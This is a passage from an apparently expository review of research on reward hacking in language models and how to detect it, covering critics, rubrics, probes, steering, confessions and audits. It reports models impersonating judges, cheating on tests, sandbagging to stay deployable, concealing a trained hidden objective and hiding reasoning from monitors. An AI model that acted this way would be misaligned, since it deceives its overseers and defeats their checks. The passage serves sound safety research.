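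In training without a critic, the reward rose while the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its answers. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy also held up afterwards, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

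The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the team weakened the judge by not letting it reason at length, the critic often bluffed and made up quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critic recovered most of the lost accuracy. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, accuracy rose but the critic still exploited the judge with spurious objections.

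Debate has a more mixed record when nobody trains the debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology. Human judges, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic, improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct. Hearing from a single advocate didn't help them. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Both models answered most questions correctly before the debate, so there were fewer errors for it to correct.

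*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate as a way to produce training rewards. As Kenton and colleagues summarise it, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper also cites a study of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method worked less well as the overseen model grew stronger. Using one model as both solver and critic may help, since the critic improves along with the solver.

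### Rewarding a model for fooling its overseer

Researchers cannot measure how well oversight works on a task that nobody can check, so they use sandwiching. A weak overseer supervises a model on a task that a stronger reference can evaluate. Cotra suggested the approach in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues formalised it a year later. Kenton and colleagues' experiment has the same structure, with the answer key as the reference.

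A good result from sandwiching may only mean that the model didn't find the overseer's weakness. One group of researchers therefore rewarded the model for finding it. They added a bonus when the flawed overseer scored an output higher than the reference did, and left the reward unchanged when the two agreed. If the model still does good work under this incentive, the oversight method deserves more trust.

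The researchers tested the idea on a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A small language model, Llama 2 7B, gave a one-word clue, and a fixed program guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue. The true score was the number of good words guessed before the first bad one. With a flawless overseer, the model scored 3.29 on average. They then gave the overseer flaws, such as ignoring two of the four bad words, and compared three oversight methods.

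| Oversight method | Overseer's flaw | True score without bonus | True score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer estimates the score alone | Ignores two bad words | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Model lists the words it is aiming for | Ignores two bad words | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| A critic model challenges that list | Ignores two bad words | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| A critic model challenges that list | Underrates the similarity of two bad words | 2.60 | 2.40 |

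When the overseer worked alone, the bonus cut the true score to 1.73 while the overseer's estimate stayed at 4.00. The critic almost eliminated this problem because it named the dangerous word, so the overseer no longer had to look for it. The critic helped less when the overseer misjudged how similar words were, because the overseer still had to make that comparison.

The critic succeeds in the third row largely because the game's rules only let a critique claim that a particular bad word will come before a particular target. The researchers also gave the bonus only to the clue-giver. Kenton and colleagues' critic exploited its judge even without a bonus, so a harder test would reward the critic for deception too.

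### Testing what a score responds to

Developers can also test whether a high score depends on the right features. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, do this by rewriting an answer and having the judge score it again. They make five versions with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and five with different wording but the same format. The average fall in score gives a format sensitivity $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and a content sensitivity $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$, which they combine as

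$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value above about 0.6 raises an alarm. In one of their examples, a clear summary received 8.1 out of 10 from the judge and 7.9 from people. Its sensitivities were 0.08 and 0.15, so $G$ is about 0.35 and there is no alarm. A repetitive summary full of headings and bullet points received 8.2 from the judge but only 5.1 from people. Its sensitivities were 0.31 and −0.12, which gives about 1.6.

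That second value lies outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1 for $G$ because rewording the summary raised its score. If rewording had raised the score by more than reformatting lowered it, $G$ would have been negative and a clear case of gaming would have gone undetected. The content test also can't show how the judge would score better or worse content, because a paraphrase keeps most of the meaning.

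The full system adds two other detectors, one that tracks how closely the judge's scores follow human ratings and one that looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. The paper reports a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% on 1,200 human-labelled examples, but these figures match the best of its eight combinations of task and judge. Elsewhere, it gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system. Leaving out the stress test lowered F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694, so the test helps, but most of the performance comes from the other detectors.

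The stress test works best against hacks that depend on format. Used alone, it caught only 11–18% of confident fabrications, flattering agreement and invented citations, while the comparison with human ratings caught 67–71%.

Akter and colleagues also report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for games and simulated robots. These figures are weak evidence for the stress test, because Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) had already reported the same figures in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* for six detectors that didn't include the stress test.

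### Training one model to hack and another to notice

Stress tests need someone to guess which features a model might exploit. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a model to look for them instead. Their "Hacker" is a language model that learns to earn high scores from a frozen reward model. Their "Auditor" is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuine.

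The Hacker and the Auditor train against each other. The Hacker gets a higher reward when its response scores highly and the Auditor rates it as unlikely to be a hack. The Auditor trains on human-preferred responses, which serve as genuine examples, and on suspicious Hacker responses. A Hacker response counts as suspicious if it scores higher than the human-preferred response and its activations in the reward model differ in an unusual way from those of the rejected response. The Auditor also retrains on old hacks that were hard to detect, so that it can still recognize them.

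The team then froze the Auditor and used it to train an ordinary model. The reward became

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $R$ is the original score, $A$ is the Auditor's estimate that the response is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets the severity. With $\gamma=2$, a response that the Auditor rates at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one that it rates at 0.21 keeps only 4%. Those were its average ratings for genuine and exploitative responses, which the reward model itself scored almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89.

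In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of flattery from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the Auditor, the rate was 36.4%, and helpfulness was almost the same. The rate of cheating on coding tasks was 56.9% after ordinary training and 18.4% with the Auditor, and the model also passed slightly more held-out tests. The 18.4% rate is still well above the 3.8% rate before reinforcement learning.

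The Auditor worked less well on types of hack it hadn't seen. An Auditor trained on flattery was fairly good at recognising excessive length, and vice versa, but transfer to or from coding hacks was sometimes close to chance. This matters because a developer can't train an Auditor on a kind of hack that the Hacker never finds. It is also uncertain whether a frozen Auditor would keep working against a more capable model over much longer training.

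### Turning a reward model into a readable rubric

OpenAI's Automated Rubric Grader Optimization, or ARGO, lets developers see what a reward model has learned before they train against it. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with four steps. A language model writes candidate rubrics. A judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of responses, and the rubric's score is how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring rubrics more likely. Finally, the system rewrites the prompt to reflect which attempts worked.

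The team applied this to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of general users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for general users rewarded concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and favoured confident answers that accepted the user's premise. The expert rubric gave more weight to accuracy and penalized false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. For a reward model that compared web pages, the rubric put appearance above function, and the model preferred an attractive page with broken buttons.

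A developer could fix weaknesses like these before training. However, the best rubrics for general users agreed with the preferences on only about 76% of held-out comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Rubrics trained directly on the users' own choices reached about 64%. A model might therefore exploit a feature of the reward model that the rubric doesn't capture. Sodhi and colleagues haven't tested whether editing a learned rubric and training on it would remove the unwanted behaviour.

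### Replacing one score with many

Developers can also write the rubric first and use it as the reward. A judge checks each criterion separately, and a formula combines the results. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual one. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge thinks the criterion holds and 0 otherwise, the reward is

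$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Suppose a medical rubric gives 3 points for listing the warning signs, 2 for advising a visit to the doctor and −1 for a false claim, and totals from −1 to 5 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that lists the signs, gives the advice and makes a false claim scores 5/6, or 0.83. An accurate answer that lists the signs but omits the advice scores 4/6, or 0.67. Each criterion is easy to read and check, but the worse answer can still score higher.

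Mahmoud and colleagues separated errors by the judge from faults in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the model had newly satisfied according to its judge and measured what share a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. This is good evidence that better evaluators help.

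Using a stronger judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubric. When the panel used the rubric to compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for accuracy or avoiding a fault. The study didn't test the obvious remedy of adding more criteria for faults.

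The team found a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers are under the same model without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak judge's score kept rising well past that point.

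*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes a more careful way to build the reward, which uses programs to check criteria wherever possible, shows the judge only the evidence each criterion needs, and normalises the scores separately before combining them. Limiting the evidence makes irrelevant text less likely to influence the judge, though it could also hide signs of cheating elsewhere in the work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a rubric judge to study how they lead to hacking. Because the researchers know which biases were planted, they have a better chance of counting the hacks that a detector misses.

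### Updating the evaluator alongside the model

Wang and colleagues describe joint updating as a way to keep the evaluator reliable as the model's responses change. Developers collect outputs from the current model, get new judgements of them, retrain the evaluator and then continue training the model. The Qwen Team similarly searched for new cheating patterns between rounds.

The objection is that the model and the evaluator can settle on the same mistakes. If a similar model labels the data for the evaluator's next update, the labels may repeat the evaluator's errors, and retraining then reinforces them. Yang and colleagues warn that performance by independent criteria may stagnate or decline as the model and evaluator adapt to each other. A rising reward is also harder to interpret, because it could come from a better model or a more lenient evaluator.

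Wang and colleagues suggest bringing in preference data from outside the loop. The evidence that this would help is indirect. In Akter and colleagues' tests, comparison with human ratings caught most of the hacks that the stress test missed, and Carro and colleagues' human judges benefited from debate, while most AI judges did not. But the general users in the ARGO study rewarded confident answers that accepted their premises, and more data from the same people would probably reinforce that preference.

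Their other suggestion is adversarial training, which has more direct support. Beigi and colleagues compared several defences against cheating on coding tasks. Retraining the reward model on adversarial examples from an earlier method reduced the cheating rate from 56.9% to 36.4%, and retraining it on the Hacker's outputs reduced it to 32.3%. Using the Auditor during training reduced it to 18.4%. Beigi and colleagues think the Auditor worked better because a model can eventually find a way around a single repair. Kenton and colleagues also found that critics that didn't train alongside the solver were no better than having no critic.

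Both experiments updated only part of the evaluation. Kenton and colleagues kept the judge fixed. Beigi and colleagues froze the reward model throughout and froze the Auditor before the final training. The experiments show that adversarial pressure can expose weaknesses, but not whether a judge and a model would stay honest over many rounds if both kept changing.

Akter and colleagues propose two checks for that case but have tested neither. One is to keep a frozen copy of the judge and run the stress test on it. The other is to watch for the judge suddenly agreeing more with people when the model hasn't improved, which could be a sign that the judge and the model have adapted to each other.

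## The view that detection needs the model's internal activity or its own reports

Some reward hacks leave no errors in the finished work. Suppose two models answer an exam question and write the same derivation. One worked out the answer, while the other took it from a hint in the prompt and added the derivation afterwards. If an evaluator sees only the question $x$ and the response $y$, its score $E(x,y)$ must be the same for both models, however capable the evaluator is. Training then rewards both equally, although the second model will fail when a hint is wrong. Researchers who find this argument convincing look for evidence in the model's internal activity or in its own account of what it did, because they don't expect better judges or rubrics to detect these hacks.

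### What the visible record can and can't show

The argument holds for a single response, but a developer can compare several. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) add a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours answer A, then change which answer the cue points to. If the model's answer follows the cue both times, the cue influenced it. A similar test changes the information the model is given about what its grader rewards. Neither test needs access to the model's internals, but the developer must guess which influence to vary, and rerunning a long coding task takes a lot of compute.

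The argument also weakens as the evaluator sees more of the run. The record of commands can reveal a copied bug fix, for example, and it often includes a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before answering or acting. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a monitor that read an OpenAI model's reasoning could catch far more reward hacking in coding tasks than one that saw only actions and outputs. GPT-4o worked as the monitor even though it was weaker than the model it watched.

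The main reason to examine a model's internal activity is that models often don't write down what influenced them. Before special training, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, mentioned a cue's influence in only 8% of the cases where Turpin and colleagues could show that the cue had changed its answer. After reinforcement learning that rewarded it for following cues, the model followed them almost every time and mentioned their influence in 11% of cases. Wang and colleagues describe a similar result for more advanced reasoning models, in which reinforcement learning made the models rely more on hints without a matching rise in disclosure.

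The problem may be growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings don't show that the models conceal hacks, but they do mean that less of the computation is visible in the text a monitor reads.

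### Probes and sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes each token, which is a word or part of one, every layer updates a long list of numbers called activations, $h$. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability, $p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples. The raw activations are hard to interpret because each one contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features match concepts that people recognise.

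Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, combined sparse autoencoders with probes. They fine-tuned two versions each of Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, one on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit flawed ways of scoring harmless tasks. They used sparse autoencoders to turn the activations in each of the last four layers into 8,000 features, then trained a probe on each layer to tell which version had produced the activations. Their monitor averaged the probes' estimates over all tokens and layers and flagged a response if the average was at least 0.5.

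The researchers then fine-tuned more versions on mixtures of the two datasets, which the monitor had never seen, and compared its flags with GPT-4o's verdicts on the responses. The table gives the F1 scores, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Share of hacking examples in fine-tuning | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
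| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The monitor and GPT-4o agreed perfectly on the versions trained only on ordinary instructions. The monitor can also raise an alarm before a response is complete. The best moment varies by model, since the signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's.

These scores are less impressive than they look. The probes learned to recognise which version of the model was running, not which responses were hacks, so they may have picked up other effects of the fine-tuning data, such as its style. A high rate of hacking can also produce a high F1 score. If 90% of a version's responses were hacks, a monitor that flagged everything would have an F1 score of about 0.95.

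The comparison with GPT-4o also can't show whether monitoring the model's internal activity catches hacks that the output hides, which is the main reason to do it. When the monitor flags a response that GPT-4o classifies as honest, the monitor may have found such a hack or may be wrong, and the F1 score counts both cases as errors.

### Energy loss in the final layer

A simpler signal needs no probe. In Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, the "energy" of a list of activations is the sum of their absolute values, written $\lVert h\rVert_1$. A layer's energy loss is the energy that goes in minus the energy that comes out, averaged over the tokens of a response:

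$$\Delta E=\lVert h^{\text{in}}\rVert_1-\lVert h^{\text{out}}\rVert_1$$

The team trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on dialogue and summarization. Energy loss in the final layer rose throughout reinforcement learning, most of all in responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacks. These responses were mostly better suited to getting a high score from the reward model than to answering the user's question, for example because they were repetitive or too cautious. GPT-4's labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time.

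To explain the link, Miao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the mutual information $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much the response $Y$ depends on the prompt $X$:

$$I(X;Y)\le\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E+\alpha)^2\big]+\log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a positive constant, and $\alpha$ is the layer's average output energy minus its average input energy. So $\alpha$ is the negative of the average energy loss, and the squared term is the variance of energy loss across prompts. If training raised the loss equally on every prompt, the limit wouldn't change. A lower limit also wouldn't prove that responses had become less relevant. The better evidence is a separate measurement, in which responses with very high energy loss depended less on their context.

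Energy loss is still unproven as a detector. The main evidence is that hacked and normal responses have different distributions of energy loss, which doesn't establish how many hacks a given threshold would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. The signal also seems suited to only some hacks. A coding agent that rewrites a test report is responding closely to its task, so there is little reason to expect its energy loss to stand out.

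Miao and colleagues mainly used the signal in training, where they subtracted a penalty from the reward when energy loss moved away from its original level. GPT-4 compared the resulting Llama 3 model with one trained with the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty on one set of general instructions. It preferred the first model in 51% of comparisons and the second in 20%. A separate problem is whether a signal stays informative once training penalizes it.

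### Steering a model away from hacking

A signal that accompanies hacking may not help cause it. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* by changing the model's activations while it worked. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass only by hacking. Without changes to its activations, the model hacked 27% of these tasks and solved 75% of the same problems when the tests were correct.

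The team had transcripts of up to 120 turns, in which another model, GLM-5, had labelled passages where the model hacked or declined to hack. Using 24 of these transcripts, they calculated how the average activations in hacking passages differed from those in the rest of the transcript, and did the same for declining passages. They then scaled the two differences to the same length and subtracted the second from the first to get a hacking direction. The two differences were partly alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, probably because both kinds of passage come when the model is about to finish. Without the subtraction, a probe might partly detect that the model is about to finish, rather than that it is hacking.

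To steer the model, the researchers limited how far its activations could go in the hacking direction. If $v$ is the direction and $\tau$ the limit, the rule is

$$h\leftarrow h-\max(0,\;v\cdot h-\tau)\,v$$

This leaves the activations unchanged until the reading $v\cdot h$ exceeds $\tau$. The best versions cut hacking to 3% or less without significantly changing the share of ordinary problems solved. Another method added a direction learned by optimisation at every reasoning token, which cut hacking to 0% while the model solved 82% of ordinary problems. Directions found in coding tasks also reduced hacking on text tasks from School of Reward Hacks, after the team adjusted the thresholds.

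These results are better evidence that the directions affect hacking than a correlation would be. But adding written principles against reward hacking to the prompt cut the hacking rate to 2%, so steering was hardly needed on these tasks. Meek and colleagues expect written instructions to weaken over long contexts, which would give steering an advantage. The hacking direction also wasn't specific to hacking, since steering the model along it while it wrote short stories made the characters lie more often.

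In the transcripts, the reading was also especially volatile just before a hack, and the researchers suspect that its peak is a better warning than its average. If a probe gave 20 tokens a probability of 0.95 and the other 480 a probability of 0.1, the average would be only 0.13, and Wilhelm and colleagues' rule would miss the hack.

### Rewarding a model for confessing

Another way to get evidence is to ask the model. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps the reward for cheating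 and earns another for the admission. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used this procedure in 25% of training, on different examples from the ordinary tasks.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. This appears to be a share of all responses, not just the bad ones. If the model misbehaved in 20% of responses, it would have failed to confess more than a fifth of its misbehaviour. OpenAI found that almost all the misses came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake that the model hadn't noticed. This suggests that the model rarely hid misbehaviour on purpose, but a model can't report a hack that it doesn't recognise.

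Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model trained to confess need not learn to fool the confession judge, because honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward for confessing. Suppose a coding model has a 10% chance of solving a task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so it does better by cheating. Denying that it cheated might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but pointing to the line that tricked the tests should convince the judge more often.

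An experiment with a weak judge supports this view. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words, and the judge's verdicts on the answers became less accurate. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

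The argument is weaker for subtle hacks. An admission is easy to check because the judge knows where to look, but a report that nothing went wrong is as hard to check as the original work. If the judge accepts a false denial with probability $q$ and an honest confession with probability $p$, honesty is the better strategy only when $p>q$. In the word-counting task, $q$ probably fell once the judge had to consider each instruction separately. If a hack is so well hidden that the judge accepts 95% of denials, it would have to accept more than 95% of honest confessions, and the incentive to confess would be small at best. Confession training therefore protects least against the hacks that are also hardest for other evaluators to detect.

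A confession may also report what happened without explaining why. In a later training run by Barak and colleagues, confessions generally improved but seemed to get worse in a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. The confessions reported that the model had submitted wrong answers but often omitted the reason, which was to stay below a score that would prevent its deployment. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline. They also found that a monitor often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though many of the tests were about the influence of a hint, which confessions aren't designed to report. However, confessions work even when the model writes no chain of thought.

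### Teaching a model to admit what influenced it

Turpin and colleagues propose verbalisation fine-tuning, which tries to make the model's chain of thought more honest before reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to cheat. They collected cases in which Llama 3.1 8B had followed a cue without mentioning it. Claude Sonnet 4 then took the reasoning Llama had written when the cue was absent and edited it to follow the cue and admit doing so. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these edited examples, which covered two kinds of cue.

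The next stage was reinforcement learning on seven kinds of cue. In 90% of questions, it rewarded the wrong answer that the cue suggested. Before this stage, a third version of the model had instead learned to ignore cues. The table covers the five kinds of cue that neither preparation had used. It shows undetected hacks, meaning answers that follow the cue without admitting it, as a share of all answers.

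| Preparation | Admits the cue before reinforcement learning | Admits the cue afterwards | Undetected hacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three models ended up following the cues at least 99% of the time, so verbalisation fine-tuning made hacks visible but did not prevent them. Training the model to ignore cues looked better at first, with 2.5% undetected hacks before reinforcement learning, compared with 6% for verbalisation fine-tuning. But once the reward favoured the cues, the model trained to ignore them followed them without saying so.

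An admission is useful only if the model doesn't make it every time. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model correctly made no admission in 97% of cases where a new cue hadn't affected its answer. Balanced accuracy averages that figure with the share of real influences that the model admits. It rose from 68% to a peak of 77% during training and then fell to 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. By then the model was admitting influence almost every time. Those admissions were nearly always true in this setting, but in a setting with fewer hacks, admitting influence that often would produce many false alarms.

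The cues also resembled each other, and the model could exploit them without reasoning. When the researchers left three kinds of cue out of reinforcement learning, undetected hacks on those cues came to 15% with fine-tuning, compared with 63% without it. The researchers warn that for harder exploits, teaching a model to discuss hacks might lead it to find ones it would otherwise have missed.

### Auditing a model trained to hide its objective

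Confessions and verbalisation fine-tuning both train a model to be open, but an audit has to work on a model that may have learned to hide its behaviour. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and conceal this aim, then had four teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on invented documents describing about 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as higher scores for responses that recommend films or include unnecessary decimal places. Further training rewarded responses that exploited most of these biases, and the model also began to exploit five that the researchers had left out of this training.

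At first, an automated interviewer could get the model to reveal its aim. After the researchers trained the model to resist such questions, admissions fell almost to zero, even when the interviewer already knew the aim. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation also failed, as did having it complete a description of an assistant's strange behaviour. In the original exercise, these two indirect methods had produced relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively.

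A sparse autoencoder did better. One of its features became active when the model quoted a country's population, added pointless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. The feature was also active on the invented documents, which suggests that the model had linked these different habits to what it had learned about reward models, a link that no single response would reveal. But the researchers knew what to look for, and in the original Llama model the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether finding the feature would have led an audit team to the hidden objective.

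More recent tools produce text instead of a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation match the original. On a benchmark that requires a full investigation of a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool outperformed the alternatives, even without access to the model's training data. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

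### Where the labels come from

Looking inside a model still requires an outside evaluator, because a probe needs labels. Meek and colleagues used labels from GLM-5, which had an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels. Wilhelm and colleagues used GPT-4o to test their monitor, and Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify hacks. If the evaluator consistently misses one kind of hack, a probe trained on its labels learns to treat that kind as honest.

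Faulty labels can also make a better probe look worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are hacks and the judge recognises only 70 of them. Measured against the judge's labels, a probe that flags exactly those 70 has a perfect F1 score, while one that flags all 100 scores 0.82 because 30 of its correct flags are counted as false alarms. A developer who chose between the probes on this test would pick the one that repeats the judge's mistakes. A probe can outperform its labels if the hacks the judge missed produce internal activity similar to those it caught, but showing this requires another way to establish which runs are hacks.

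The best experiments here build that source of ground truth into the task. A pass on an impossible test reveals a hack, changing a cue shows whether it influenced an answer, and Sheshadri and colleagues knew their model's objective because they had put it there. These methods rely much less on a judge, but the hacks they produce may differ from those that arise unplanned, so a probe that works on planted hacks still has to be tested on unplanned ones.

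In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a shift from fully reverse-engineering models to problems with more direct practical value, and Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly because models may come to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Tools that translate activations into text still call for caution, because they are trained to produce descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt, whether or not those descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings about Claude with independent methods.

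## Does a detector stay reliable when the model is trained against it?

A developer with a monitor that catches reward hacks can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor flags a response, or can keep the monitor out of training and use it only to check the result. Supporters of penalties point out that a monitor that never affects training can't stop a hack from becoming more common during training. Opponents reply that a penalty trains the model to avoid being flagged, which it can do either by working honestly or by hacking in ways the monitor misses. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that when a model was penalized for hacks a monitor saw in its chain of thought, it could keep hacking while its reasoning revealed less.

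### The case for holding a monitor back

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, explains the case for holding monitors back with an example. Suppose 10% of the models a developer might train are aligned, which here means that they do what the developer wants. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of the others. If the developer trains models by randomly chosen methods and discards every one that fails, the chance that a passing model is aligned is

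$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=50\%$$

Now suppose the developer penalizes models during training for failing the test, and a small change can make a misaligned model pass. Almost every model will then pass, but still only about 10% will be aligned. MacDermott compares this to finding a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. The test works if they didn't expect it, but not if someone has already advertised a prize for the translation.

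A developer who holds the test back from training would have to train five or six models on average to get one that passes, since only 18% pass in the example. Holding the test back also helps less when aligned models are rare. As MacDermott acknowledges, if 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. If the available training methods tend to succeed or fail together, trying another one may not help. A developer who uses test results to choose the next method is also optimising against the test, though much less strongly than by training against it.

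*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects that training and testing aren't cleanly separate, because an ordinary training objective already contains many signals that are correlated with alignment. The developer must choose which signals to train on and which to reserve for testing, and the reserved ones determine how well anyone can measure alignment afterwards.

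At least one independent check seems necessary, because the training evaluator's own readings can't show whether it still works. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the same verifier readings can occur whether correctness is rising or falling.

### Errors that a model can learn

Whether training ruins an evaluator depends partly on what kind of errors it makes. An error is random if it depends only on whether the response is right, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the task or the response. Suppose a verifier accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of correct ones, both at random. If $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

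$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=a+(1-a-b)\,r^*$$

Group relative policy optimization uses only the differences in reward between attempts, so the constant $a$ cancels out. Correct answers still score $1-a-b$ higher than incorrect ones on average. If the verifier accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, the gap is 0.4, so training still favors correct answers, but with a weaker signal.

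Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a set of maths problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, so tolerance varies between models.

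A model can learn to trigger a systematic error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting errors in a perfect verifier for arithmetic problems. Random errors delayed training, but both models still finished near their usual level. When the verifier also accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, almost every wrong answer was close enough to be accepted by about step 50, and progress stalled. When it accepted any answer containing a chosen keyword, one keyword led to a plateau and another cut final accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

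To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated what they call the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$:

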